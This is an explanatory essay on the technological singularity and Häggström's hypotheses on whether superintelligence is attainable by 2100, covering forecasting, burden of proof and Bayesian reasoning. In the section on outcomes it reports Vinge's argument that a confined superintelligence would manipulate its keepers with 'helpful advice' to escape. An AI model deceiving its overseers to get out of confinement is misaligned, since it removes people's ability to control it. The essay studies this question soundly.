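# The technological singularity: is superintelligence hard or easy to achieve by 2100?

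## What the technological singularity claims

The technological singularity is the predicted point at which superintelligence arrives and people can no longer use their present models to foresee human affairs. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition, a superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all areas of thought. Nobody has built one. Forecasts of when somebody will date back to the 1960s, and some critics doubt that machines can ever think. Much of the disagreement about the singularity arises because people use the word for several different predictions.

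### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend and one of the founders of computing, about the ever faster progress of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The passage doesn't mention intelligent machines. Later writers usually credit von Neumann with the phrase, but Ulam was summarizing the conversation without quotation marks, so it is uncertain which of them chose the word.

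In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, its successor could do the same, and there would "unquestionably" be what Good called an intelligence explosion. People would never need to invent anything again, he added, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how they could control it. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the twentieth century ended. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building one early.

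In this argument, Good assumes a machine that already surpasses every human at every intellectual task, and he gives no reason to think that anyone can build it. His "unquestionably" is also too strong, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and the series could then slow down and stop. Whether it would depends on how fast the difficulty rises compared with the machines' ability.

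In a 1983 magazine article, and again at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vernor Vinge used the word "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer. His symposium paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this prediction largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He described four possible routes: computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, large computer networks might do so together with their users, people might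 become so closely linked with their computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

Vinge expected a break with the past because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argued that minds running such experiments at much higher speeds would surpass humans by about as much as humans surpass other animals. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

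Vinge also described how he might be wrong. Some researchers suspected that single neurons do far more computation than most people assumed. If they were right, the computers of the time were as much as ten billion times less powerful than a brain. In that case, Vinge thought, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work, and the runaway would never start.

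The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide readership and moved the predicted date to 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected computers to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s.

The forecasting group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), reconstructed the arithmetic behind that year. Kurzweil estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. In the early 2030s, by his projections, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world would spend $10¹² a year on computers. Each year's new machines would then add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second, as much as all of humanity. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶, and a single year's production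 would be a billion times humanity's total. Kurzweil reserved the name "singularity" for this later stage because he did not think matching humanity's total was profound enough.

AI Impacts found no clear reason why the disruption should not come until 2045, and also objected that Kurzweil never measured progress in software against progress in hardware. The 2045 date is therefore a threshold Kurzweil chose, and by his own account machines pass human intelligence well before it. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps the 2045 date, but the book's jacket puts superintelligence in the 2030s. The earlier date is the relevant one for when superintelligence arrives.

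### Why nothing has to become infinite

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined, and near that point the function may grow without limit. For example, 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it has no value at x = 0. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations give an infinite density.

The technological singularity involves no point at which growth becomes infinite. A quantity that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and about a million times larger after twenty, but it is always finite. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that growth would stay finite and would only look vertical to people who had not enhanced their own minds. In 2024 he called the word a metaphor for present-day people's inability to comprehend such a radical change. The technological singularity is better compared to a black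 hole's event horizon, which outside observers cannot see past because no light escapes from behind it.

Growth in machine intelligence may well reach a limit, but superintelligence could still be possible if that limit is far enough above the human level. The common objection that nothing in nature grows forever therefore does not rule out superintelligence.

### Three ideas under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, complained in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that people were conflating three schools of thought. For each school, he described a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

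*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's idea that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Kurzweil claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which would fit about 20,000 years of progress, at the rate of the year 2000, into the twenty-first century. The bold version adds that progress follows curves smooth enough for people to predict when future inventions, including AI, will arrive.

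In Vinge's *event horizon* version, human brains have produced all technology so far, and once technology produces better minds, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. In the bold version of this claim, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being just as smart. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To predict its moves, a person would have to play as well as it did. One reply is that a weak player who cannot guess a single move can still predict who will win.

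The idea of an *intelligence explosion* comes from Good, and Yudkowsky counted himself among its advocates. If intelligence produces technology, and technology can raise intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. In the bold version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches superintelligence.

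The modest core claims support one another, but the bold versions conflict. For example, extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 assumes that the future stays predictable, which contradicts the bold event horizon claim. It also assumes that the pace stays the same after machines take over the research, which contradicts the bold intelligence explosion claim.

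The mixture is still in use nearly twenty years later. *AI singularity explained* (Shivam, 2026) collects that year's statements from the heads of AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". In July Elon Musk said that the singularity had arrived, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said much the same on a podcast. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026) that he believed the singularity was in its early stages because AI had begun to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes on its own.

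Asked whether the singularity had come, the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered "No, and nor does Altman", because Altman's own forecasts put the necessary abilities years away. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) reported his reply and noted that the parties share no definition. Russell is right if the singularity means the arrival of superintelligence, but there is plenty of evidence from 2026 for a singularity that means accelerating change. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Bostrom said that AI systems that summer had a large gap because they could not keep learning from experience. He compared using one to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

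### Human-level AI, self-improvement and explosion

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly every intellectual task a person can do. A program that could prove theorems mathematicians cannot would still not qualify if it could not do some ordinary office job. Superintelligence must have the same breadth and also far outperform the best people.

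Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. He called a human-like mind that merely runs very fast "weakly superhuman", and doubted that speed was the important part. He suggested that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would not add up to any human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would require a better kind of mind. Bostrom's definition allows either kind, since it concerns performance and not how a mind achieves it.

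Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. It comes in degrees. In June 2025 Altman wrote of a "larval version" of it, as Shivam reported, and distinguished this from an AI that rewrites its own code with no human involved. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that keeps getting faster until it produces superintelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" interchangeably for a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. It is better to keep the terms separate, because AI can help improve AI at a steady or falling rate without an explosion, and superintelligence could also come from decades of ordinary human research.

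The loop's speed depends on which parts of AI development it includes. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes a loop in software alone, one that also includes chip technology, and one that includes chip production as well. AI will probably take over the software work first, and the software loop has the shortest delays because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory.

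### Arrival, suddenness and outcome

People who argue about the singularity tend to treat three claims as one: that superintelligence will arrive, that it will arrive suddenly, and that the result will be either catastrophic or very good. The dispute over 2100 is about the first claim. In 2017, the mathematician Olle Häggström framed that dispute as a choice between a "hard" and an "easy" hypothesis.

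Kurzweil and Vinge both expected machines to far surpass people, but they disagreed about how suddenly it would happen. Kurzweil rejects a sudden break. He leaves more than fifteen years between human-level AI and his singularity, and expects people to merge with the machines and adapt as they go. Vinge expected the runaway to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He thought that it might surprise even the researchers who set it off, and he wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" later.

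A fast self-improvement loop would shorten the wait between human-level AI and superintelligence, but a slow one could still finish by 2100. If human-level AI came in 2040 and superintelligence took another fifty years, it would arrive in 2090.

People also disagree about whether the singularity would be good for humanity. Altman expects it to be "hugely positive", according to TechCentral, while Vinge listed human extinction among the possibilities. Vinge was arguing in part with the engineer Eric Drexler, who agreed that superhuman intelligence was coming soon and was a threat, but thought people could use its results safely by confining it or binding it with rules. Against confinement, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, he thought, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful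 advice" that happened to set them free. He also believed that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and that competition would favour machines without them. These arguments concern what would follow if superintelligence existed, so someone who thinks it is centuries away can accept them all.

Whether superintelligence arrives still matters for catastrophic risk. The chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence by 2100 equals the chance that superintelligence arrives by then, multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe if it does. If the chance of catastrophe given arrival is 10 percent, a 90 percent chance of arrival makes the risk 9 percent, and a 1 percent chance makes it 0.1 percent. Even 0.1 percent is hardly negligible if the catastrophe is extinction. Harms from less capable AI, such as its use in cyberattacks, do not depend on whether superintelligence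 arrives.

The date also determines how long people have to prepare. Good's argument was conditional on the machine being docile enough to help people control it, and its builders would have to make it so before they switched it on. Later generations can do much of that work with better tools if superintelligence is out of reach until after 2100, but people already alive will have to do it if superintelligence is within reach in the next few decades.

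## The two hypotheses about 2100

Häggström stated his two hypotheses in response to a seminar in Gothenburg in May 2016. Two of his colleagues, the computational linguist Shalom Lappin and the computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi, gave a joint talk there called *AI dangers: imagined and real*. They spent much of it attacking Häggström's book *Here Be Dragons* (2016) and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). They were most annoyed by the idea that people might create superintelligent machines within a century or so. A Facebook argument with Dubhashi finally prompted Häggström to reply on his blog in February 2017. His post is mainly about which side has the burden of proof, and he set out the two hypotheses to discuss that question.

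### What both sides granted

By Häggström's account, all three men thought that human intelligence arises from physical processes rather than a divine spark, so at least one arrangement of matter, the brain, produces it. They also agreed that evolution had probably come nowhere near the best possible mind when it produced the human brain. If so, other arrangements of matter would be vastly more intelligent than a person, and superintelligence is possible in principle.

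The argument depends on the claim about evolution as well as the one about physics. Someone could accept that brains are physical and still think that they are close to the limit of how intelligent a physical system can be. In that case, machines might equal people but never greatly exceed them.

Possibility in principle doesn't settle whether people can build the thing. No law of physics forbids a crewed flight to another star, for example, but nobody knows how to make one. Häggström put the remaining question as a choice between two hypotheses:

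- The hard hypothesis (H1): superintelligence is "not attainable (other than possibly by extreme luck) by human technological progress" by 2100.
- The easy hypothesis (H2): superintelligence is "within reach of human technological progress, if allowed to continue unhampered", by 2100.

He admitted that the wording was somewhat vague, and stipulated that exactly one of the two is true. H1 has no "unhampered" clause of its own, but the stipulation requires reading one into it. If people could build a superintelligence by 2100 but decided not to, H2 would be true, and so would H1 if it meant only that no superintelligence will exist by 2100. H1 therefore has to mean the opposite of H2, that even unhampered progress would not bring superintelligence within reach by 2100 without extreme luck.

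### Which routes count

The phrase "human technological progress" allows any method. Kurzweil proposed scanning the human brain and copying its computational structures to faster hardware, and Häggström counted this proposal as evidence for H2. It is a form of whole brain emulation, scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. A copy that ran at the original's speed would only be human-level AI, so this method produces superintelligence only if the copies become much faster or better than the original brains.

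Research done by AI systems should also count as "human" progress, since people built the systems. *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (Häggström, 2026) describes a future in which companies run hundreds of thousands or even millions of digital AI researchers and superintelligence emerges within months. If "human" progress excluded their work, H1 could be true even in a world that had superintelligence, which Häggström can hardly have meant.

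It is less clear whether enhanced human brains would count as superintelligence. Häggström's 2017 post was about superintelligent machines, which he defined as vastly exceeding current human capabilities in general intelligence, including prediction, planning and optimization across many domains. A person with a genetically improved brain is not a machine. But the two hypotheses use only the word "superintelligence", and Bostrom's definition covers any mind. Under that definition, H2 would be true if biologists could produce vastly more intelligent people by 2100. The word "current" in Häggström's definition matters because without it, every improvement to human brains would raise the standard that machines had to beat.

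### How much luck is extreme

H1 could still be true if somebody created a superintelligence by a fluke in 2090, because a lucky success would not make the problem easy. Häggström gave an example of an obstacle that would make superintelligence hard: a mathematical proof that no algorithm can find a working design except by blind search through a space the size of the Library of Babel, which in Jorge Luis Borges's story holds every possible book of a certain length. If one design in 10¹⁰⁰ worked and engineers tried 10³⁰ of them at random, their chance of success would be about 10⁻⁷⁰.

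Technological progress involves ordinary luck, which mostly affects when a discovery is made. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 partly by accident, but other researchers later found more antibiotics by searching for them systematically.

Häggström gave no threshold between ordinary and extreme luck. One way to draw the line is to imagine the century running many times, with small differences in who meets whom and which experiments work. If nearly every run reaches superintelligence by 2100, H2 is true, and if only one in a million does, H1 is true. If a third of them do, it is unclear from the wording which hypothesis is true, because a one-in-three chance is not extreme luck, but calling a result "within reach" is a stretch when most runs miss it.

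### The deadline

The year 2100 is a round number close to the "century or so" in dispute at the seminar. With this cutoff, someone who expects superintelligence in 2150 and someone who thinks it will never come both accept H1, while H2 covers every date from now until 2100. "Relatively easy" could therefore describe something that takes thousands of researchers until the 2090s.

The year superintelligence arrives does not settle which hypothesis is true unless one also knows what, if anything, held progress back. If it arrives in 2103 after a century of unhampered progress, H1 is true. But if governments had stopped the research for ten of those years, superintelligence would probably have arrived in about 2093 without the stop, so H2 would be true.

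### What counts as hampering

Suppose a treaty stops all research towards superintelligence from 2035 for the rest of the century, or a war destroys the world's chip factories in 2035. No superintelligence exists in 2100, but H2 is still true if the research would otherwise have succeeded by then. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, has described futures in which a surveillance state bans certain AI research, people return to a pre-technological way of life, or humanity destroys itself first. All of these futures are compatible with both H1 and H2, and people living in them might never find out which was true.

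Häggström had a practical reason to include the clause. He wanted to know whether H2 is true partly because, if it is, people should try to make the consequences benign. A plain forecast that superintelligence will arrive would turn out false if people took it as a warning and stopped development. When a reader of the post raised the problem of giving AI safe goals, Häggström replied that researchers might or might not agree to postpone superintelligence until they had solved it.

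Unlike a treaty, a technical obstacle that nobody can overcome by 2100 fits H1. In his May 2026 essay *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, Häggström imagines developers who could overcome either a technical obstacle or heavy safety regulation alone, but give up because they face both. By the 2017 wording, H2 is true in this case, provided they would have overcome the technical obstacle by 2100. H2 is also true in another case he imagines, where an obstacle delays superintelligence until 2070.

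It is less clear whether budgets, laws and shortages count as hampering. All research faces them, so if they count, nobody has ever seen unhampered progress, and believers in H2 could explain away any failure. The clause makes more sense if it refers to bans, moratoria and disasters that slow research well below its usual pace. Even then, some cases are borderline, such as a depression that halves research budgets for twenty years.

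### A six-week delay

Anthropic provided a small real example in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its goals match what people want). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

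A day later, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect with its model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, because Anthropic did not stop its other research. He thought this estimate slightly too low. Even a small effect is hard for outsiders to confirm. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on their later training anyway.

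A three-day delay would keep superintelligence from arriving by the end of 2100 only if it would otherwise have arrived in the last three of the roughly 27,000 days that remain. Repeated delays have more effect. As an experiment, Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With the waiting periods of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for legislation, the first delay would be about two months and the second about 3.5 to 5 months.

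The AI Futures Project wants much more than this. Its proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a pause in frontier AI research, according to Semafor's *View*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is to delay superintelligence until 2040. Amodei wants to slow AI development down but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". Even if the plan worked, sixty years would remain before 2100. If superintelligence is only a few years away, as the plan's supporters fear, only a halt lasting most of the century could keep it from arriving by 2100, whereas a three-year pause would be enough if it would otherwise arrive in 2098.

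### Attainable is not the same as forecast

Nobody walked on the Moon in the 1980s, although several people had done so a decade earlier and it was plainly within reach. In the same way, H2 can be true without anyone ever building a superintelligence. The two hypotheses relate to the chance of arrival as follows:

P(arrival by 2100) = P(H2) × P(arrival by 2100, given H2) + P(H1) × P(arrival by extreme luck, given H1)

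The last term is tiny by definition. If a forecaster thinks H2 is 80 percent likely, and that somebody will build a superintelligence by 2100 with 75 percent probability if H2 is true, the chance of arrival is about 60 percent. Part of the remaining 40 percent is doubt about the technology, and the rest is the possibility that a treaty, a war or a deliberate choice prevents it. The forecast of arrival is therefore lower than the forecaster's confidence in H2, and the gap grows as a successful ban becomes more likely.

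H2 also doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because superintelligence could come slowly. In a blog post about whether such hypotheses are scientific, Häggström (2013) used the more specific example that an intelligence explosion is likely to happen around 2100. The 2017 version leaves out the explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and that an explosion would probably follow. H2 requires more than their first claim, since human-level AI is not enough, but it doesn't require the second.

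Many researchers took a slow route to superintelligence seriously. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025 copy) reports Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2012 and 2013 survey of several groups of experts. They asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of human-level AI, and within thirty. The median answers were 10 percent for two years and 75 percent for thirty. Among highly cited researchers, the medians were 5 and 50 percent.

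### Where doubts about possibility belong

In the third footnote to the 2017 post, Häggström addressed readers who doubt that superintelligence is possible even in principle. He told them to add the negations of the statements they doubt to H2 as further alternatives. This is a mistake, probably a slip of the pen. H2 would then become "superintelligence is within reach by 2100, or it is impossible", so a proof that superintelligence is impossible would also prove H2, the easy hypothesis.

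Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible counts toward H1. If no arrangement of matter can be superintelligent, people cannot attain superintelligence by 2100, so H1 is true without an extra clause. For example, if a reader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that superintelligence is impossible and, if it is possible, a 60 percent chance that it is within reach by 2100, the probability of H2 is 0.95 × 0.6 = 57 percent, and that of H1 is 43 percent. The footnote would wrongly add the 5 percent to H2, making it 62 percent likely.

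### Häggström's change of mind

In 2017 Häggström wrote that neither hypothesis was obviously more plausible. When a commenter accused him of having a locked-in position, he replied that the commenter had a strong opinion about H1 and H2 but he himself did not.

Häggström later recalled in *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"* that the crucial transition had long seemed to him "most likely at least decades away". From about 2019 he gradually came to expect it sooner. In early 2023 he came into contact with Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, and realized that he had to take seriously "timelines measured in years, not decades". Häggström now calls the AI chapter of his 2016 book very much out of date.

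His earlier view was not H1, because a transition in the 2050s, though decades away in 2017, would still have come well before 2100. He moved from having no strong opinion about the two hypotheses to thinking that H2 is very probably true and that the remaining time may be short. But in the May 2026 essay he still considered it plausible that a severe technical obstacle would stop progress before AI could overpower humanity, since fast-growing curves tend to level off eventually, though he saw no strong reason to expect this soon. He also wants an effective moratorium on the race to superintelligence. In his essay for a Swedish magazine earlier that year, he insisted that because such an AI doesn't exist yet, "it remains possible to choose not to create it".

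## Who must prove what, and whether either hypothesis can be tested

Nobody can check today whether superintelligence will be within reach by 2100, so much of the argument is about who has the burden of proof. Lappin and Dubhashi placed it on believers in H2. Häggström (2017) blamed this view on a crude reading of the philosopher of science Karl Popper.

### White swans and missing obstacles

Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. The standard example is the claim that all swans are white. A single black swan refutes this claim and proves the opposite one, that at least one swan is not white. No number of white swans can prove the first claim or refute the second, because the next swan might be black. It therefore seems reasonable to assume that all swans are white until somebody finds one that isn't.

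Häggström says his critics treated superintelligent machines like black swans, so that H1 would stand until somebody built one. He says they dismissed all the evidence for H2 as showing "mere logical possibility", and that they mentioned one potential complication with Kurzweil's plan to scan the human brain and considered the matter closed. Häggström calls people who argue like this "vulgopopperians", who know some Popper, are fond of the asymmetry in the swan example, and use it to put nearly the whole burden of proof on whichever hypothesis they dislike.

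He then imagined a vulgopopperian who dislikes H1. This person argues that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be a reason, such as a proof that no method of finding a design beats blind search. Nobody has identified one, so the vulgopopperian accepts H2 until somebody does. Häggström thought this was just as arbitrary as his critics' argument and concluded that people should treat the two hypotheses alike.

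Both demands are too strong. If only a working superintelligence could justify belief in H2, nobody could have a reason to prepare for one until it existed. H1 can be true even if no obstacle can be proved, because the work might take until 2300.

In print, the critics gave reasons for their view as well as shifting the burden of proof. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, argued that Moore's law is about hardware, that recent advances had come in narrow tasks with plenty of labelled training data, and that AI progresses in irregular spurts. These are real reasons to favour H1. But they also wrote that a meaningful probability for the singularity is difficult to compute, and that AI was too immature for credible risk assessment. It is hard to see how they could then know that the probability was "exceedingly small", even though they limited that claim to the foreseeable future.

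### A low starting probability

A critic could make a better argument than the one about swans by pointing out that most proposed technologies don't arrive when their enthusiasts expect. A new one therefore deserves a low starting probability, and believers in H2 have to supply the evidence that raises it. This is fair because evidence can change a low probability, whereas under the swan argument only a finished machine would count against H1.

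In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson considered how low the starting probability should be by asking what someone should believe in 2021 after living in isolation since 1956. Each year this person learns only how much time, labour and computing power has gone into AI research, and that human-level AI does not exist yet.

Davidson treated each year of AI research as a trial that could have produced human-level AI. The mathematician Laplace's classic rule starts with a 50 percent chance of success on the first trial, which is far too high for AI research in 1956. Davidson preferred about 1 in 300, based on how often other ambitious but feasible research goals succeed. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is 1/(300 + n). After 64 failed years, that chance has only fallen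 from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, so the failures so far are weak evidence that human-level AI is far away.

This version gives a 4 percent chance of human-level AI by 2036. Davidson also ran versions that count increases in researcher-years or computing power as trials. After combining all the versions and reserving some probability for human-level AI being impossible, he arrived at 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100 (with a plausible range of 5 to 35 percent). H2 requires superintelligence, so its starting probability should probably be somewhat lower. The critic is therefore right that even odds are too generous as a starting point, but a probability of 10 or 20 percent is still too high to justify assuming that H1 is true. Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about how well AI works.

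The philosopher David Thorstad sets a higher standard of proof. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that people should consider the singularity unlikely until they have it. He is addressing the claim that AI will take at most a few years, perhaps only months, to become many times more intelligent than the most intelligent human. H2 is a weaker claim because it allows for slow progress.

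### Why the year 2100 may not settle it

No amount of waiting can refute the claim that somebody will build a superintelligence one day, just as no number of white swans can refute the claim that a non-white swan exists. The deadline should make the claim refutable, because people can check whether a superintelligence exists when 2100 ends.

The clauses about luck and hampering give each side an excuse if its prediction fails. Defenders of H1 can attribute the arrival of superintelligence by 2100 to extreme luck, and defenders of H2 can blame a ban or a war if it doesn't arrive.

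The excuse about luck is easier to check. If four laboratories succeed within three years by different methods, luck is not a plausible explanation. A ban would leave plenty of records, but nobody could tell from them whether the research would have succeeded without it. People in 2101 would have to estimate how far the work had come when it stopped and how fast it would have continued, and they might disagree as much as people do now.

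### The chariot in Mesopotamia

Häggström had already debated whether such predictions belong to science. In October 2013, after readers had often told him he took futurist scenarios too seriously, he invited David Sumpter, a professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University, to put the sceptical case on his blog. In *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, Sumpter (2013) imagined somebody in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago who sees a wheeled chariot for the first time. This person predicts that chariots will one day run without horses, travel on tracks all over the planet at twenty times running speed, and fly to the next town to drop bombs, one of which could destroy a city. The neighbours call this nonsense and tell the visionary to get on with the harvest. The visionary then advances science by building a four-wheeled waggon to carry the crops.

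Sumpter sided with the neighbours, even though the predictions came true. By "nonsense" he meant a claim that the available data cannot support, and a passing chariot gave the neighbours very little information about bombers. From what they had seen, a four-wheeled waggon was far more probable. He wrote that scientists make models, test them against data and revise them, which they can't do for a remote event like an intelligence explosion. He suggested more testable goals, such as a person-sized robot that can walk for two minutes in a light wind without falling over.

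However, people eventually built both the waggon and the bomber, so one did not rule out the other. We can't tell how improbable the bomber was just from knowing that the waggon was more probable. The example does count against predictions with dates. If the visionary had predicted flying machines within 83 years, he would have been wrong by nearly five millennia, and no one could have discovered the mistake by studying the chariot.

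Häggström (2013) replied the next day in *No nonsense*. He pointed out that people who study the intelligence explosion do use data, including the growth of computing power and the fact that nature has produced intelligent life at least once. He compared the subject to climate science, where researchers can't directly test predictions about the climate at the end of the century but derive them from things they can test, such as the greenhouse effect and the carbon cycle. He admitted that climate science is incomparably better established.

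Häggström also took Sumpter to be arguing that an intelligence explosion must be very improbable because it is so much harder to achieve than a walking robot. He answered with the example of the Gothenburg half marathon, which he had entered 16 times and always finished. Running all 21,097.5 metres is many times harder than running the first 500, but he put his chance of finishing at about 0.97, barely below his chance of about 0.995 of completing the first 500 metres. A commenter preferred an example from rocketry. In 1919 Robert Goddard could barely make a rocket fly straight for ten metres, and a sceptic could have concluded that a trip to the Moon was extremely improbable. The trip happened fifty years later because engineers build on earlier work.

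In the comments, Sumpter said that he had never called an intelligence explosion unlikely. He could predict the half marathon because he had a model of Häggström's running, tested on Häggström and on many people like him. He didn't know where to begin modelling an intelligence explosion. He could start from bioengineering, Moore's law or programs that play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but each model would have many parameters that nobody could estimate. Some would predict an explosion and others would not. He thought it was up to Häggström to provide the data, and added that Darwin had spent five years collecting observations on a voyage round the world before he sketched his tree of life.

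Sumpter's reply seriously weakens the comparison with climate science. Climate researchers have equations connecting carbon dioxide to temperature and have checked them against measurements, but nobody has an equation connecting chip speeds to intelligence. Still, when some plausible models predict an event and others don't, it is reasonable to give the event a middling probability, with a lot of uncertainty. That is a poor basis for planning a research programme, which was Sumpter's main concern, but it doesn't justify assuming that the event won't happen.

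The two men agreed to disagree. Häggström suggested that they differed about how much deduction a given amount of observation can support in a science, and that he accepted more deduction because the question was so important. Another commenter thought that scientists' distaste for grand theories works well as long as they can wait and see what a technology does, but that waiting could be very dangerous with a machine smarter than its makers.

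### Weighing evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule tells people how far to change their minds when they learn something new. For two rival hypotheses, it is simplest in terms of odds:

P(H2 | E) / P(H1 | E) = P(H2) / P(H1) × P(E | H2) / P(E | H1)

Here E is the new evidence, and P(E | H2) is the probability of seeing it if H2 is true. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under H2 than under H1.

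Suppose an AI system passes a difficult test, which had a 50 percent chance of happening if H2 is true and a 10 percent chance if H1 is true. The likelihood ratio is 5, so someone who began with even odds should now give H2 odds of 5 to 1, a probability of about 83 percent. Someone who began at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to 5 to 4, or about 56 percent. The dispute about the burden of proof then becomes a dispute about starting odds, and enough evidence can overcome a difference in starting odds.

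Now suppose the same system passes another difficult test with the same two probabilities. We can multiply the odds by 5 again, to 25 to 1 or 96 percent, only if the two results are independent given each hypothesis. If both passes came from the same increase in computing power, the first makes the second likely under either hypothesis. The second pass might then have a probability of 0.9 under H2 and 0.8 under H1, and the odds would rise only from 5 to about 5.6. A hundred benchmark scores can be little better evidence than one if they all have the same cause.

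Choosing the probabilities is the hard part, and people should do it before they see the result. Commenters on Häggström's 2017 post argued about whether existing AI mattered. Dubhashi had complained elsewhere that talk of self-improving systems showed no understanding of where AI was at the time. Häggström answered that such arguments concern what might happen after a future breakthrough. Another commenter replied that recent progress in AI was then irrelevant to the discussion. That is true only if the progress was equally probable under H1 and H2. Anyone who counts fast progress as raising the probability of H2 must also count slow progress as lowering it.

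The absence of superintelligence is also evidence against H2. Suppose someone gives H1 and H2 even odds in January 2017 and thinks that, if H2 is true and nothing hampers progress, superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in any of the 84 years from 2017 to 2100. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2060, 40 of those years remain. The probability of reaching that date without superintelligence was 40/84, or about 0.48, under H2 and almost 1 under H1. The probability of H2 is then 0.48/(0.48 + 1), or about 32 percent. The same calculation gives 47 percent at the end of 2026 and 11 percent at the end of 2090.

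The result depends heavily on the assumed even spread. Someone who is sure that H2 means superintelligence before 2040 has to give up H2 if it hasn't arrived by then, while someone who expects it in the 2090s has hardly any reason to change their mind by 2060.

The calculation also shows how much the two clauses matter. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that nobody builds a superintelligence by 2100 even if H2 is true, because something hampers the work. If there is none by the end of 2100, the probability of H2 then falls from 50 percent to 20 percent. It would fall further only if people could establish that nothing had hampered progress. The arrival of a superintelligence would be much stronger evidence. If its probability was 75 percent under H2 and one in a million under H1, the likelihood ratio would be 750,000 in favor of H2, and very few people would still attribute the arrival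 to luck.

### What would count as arrival

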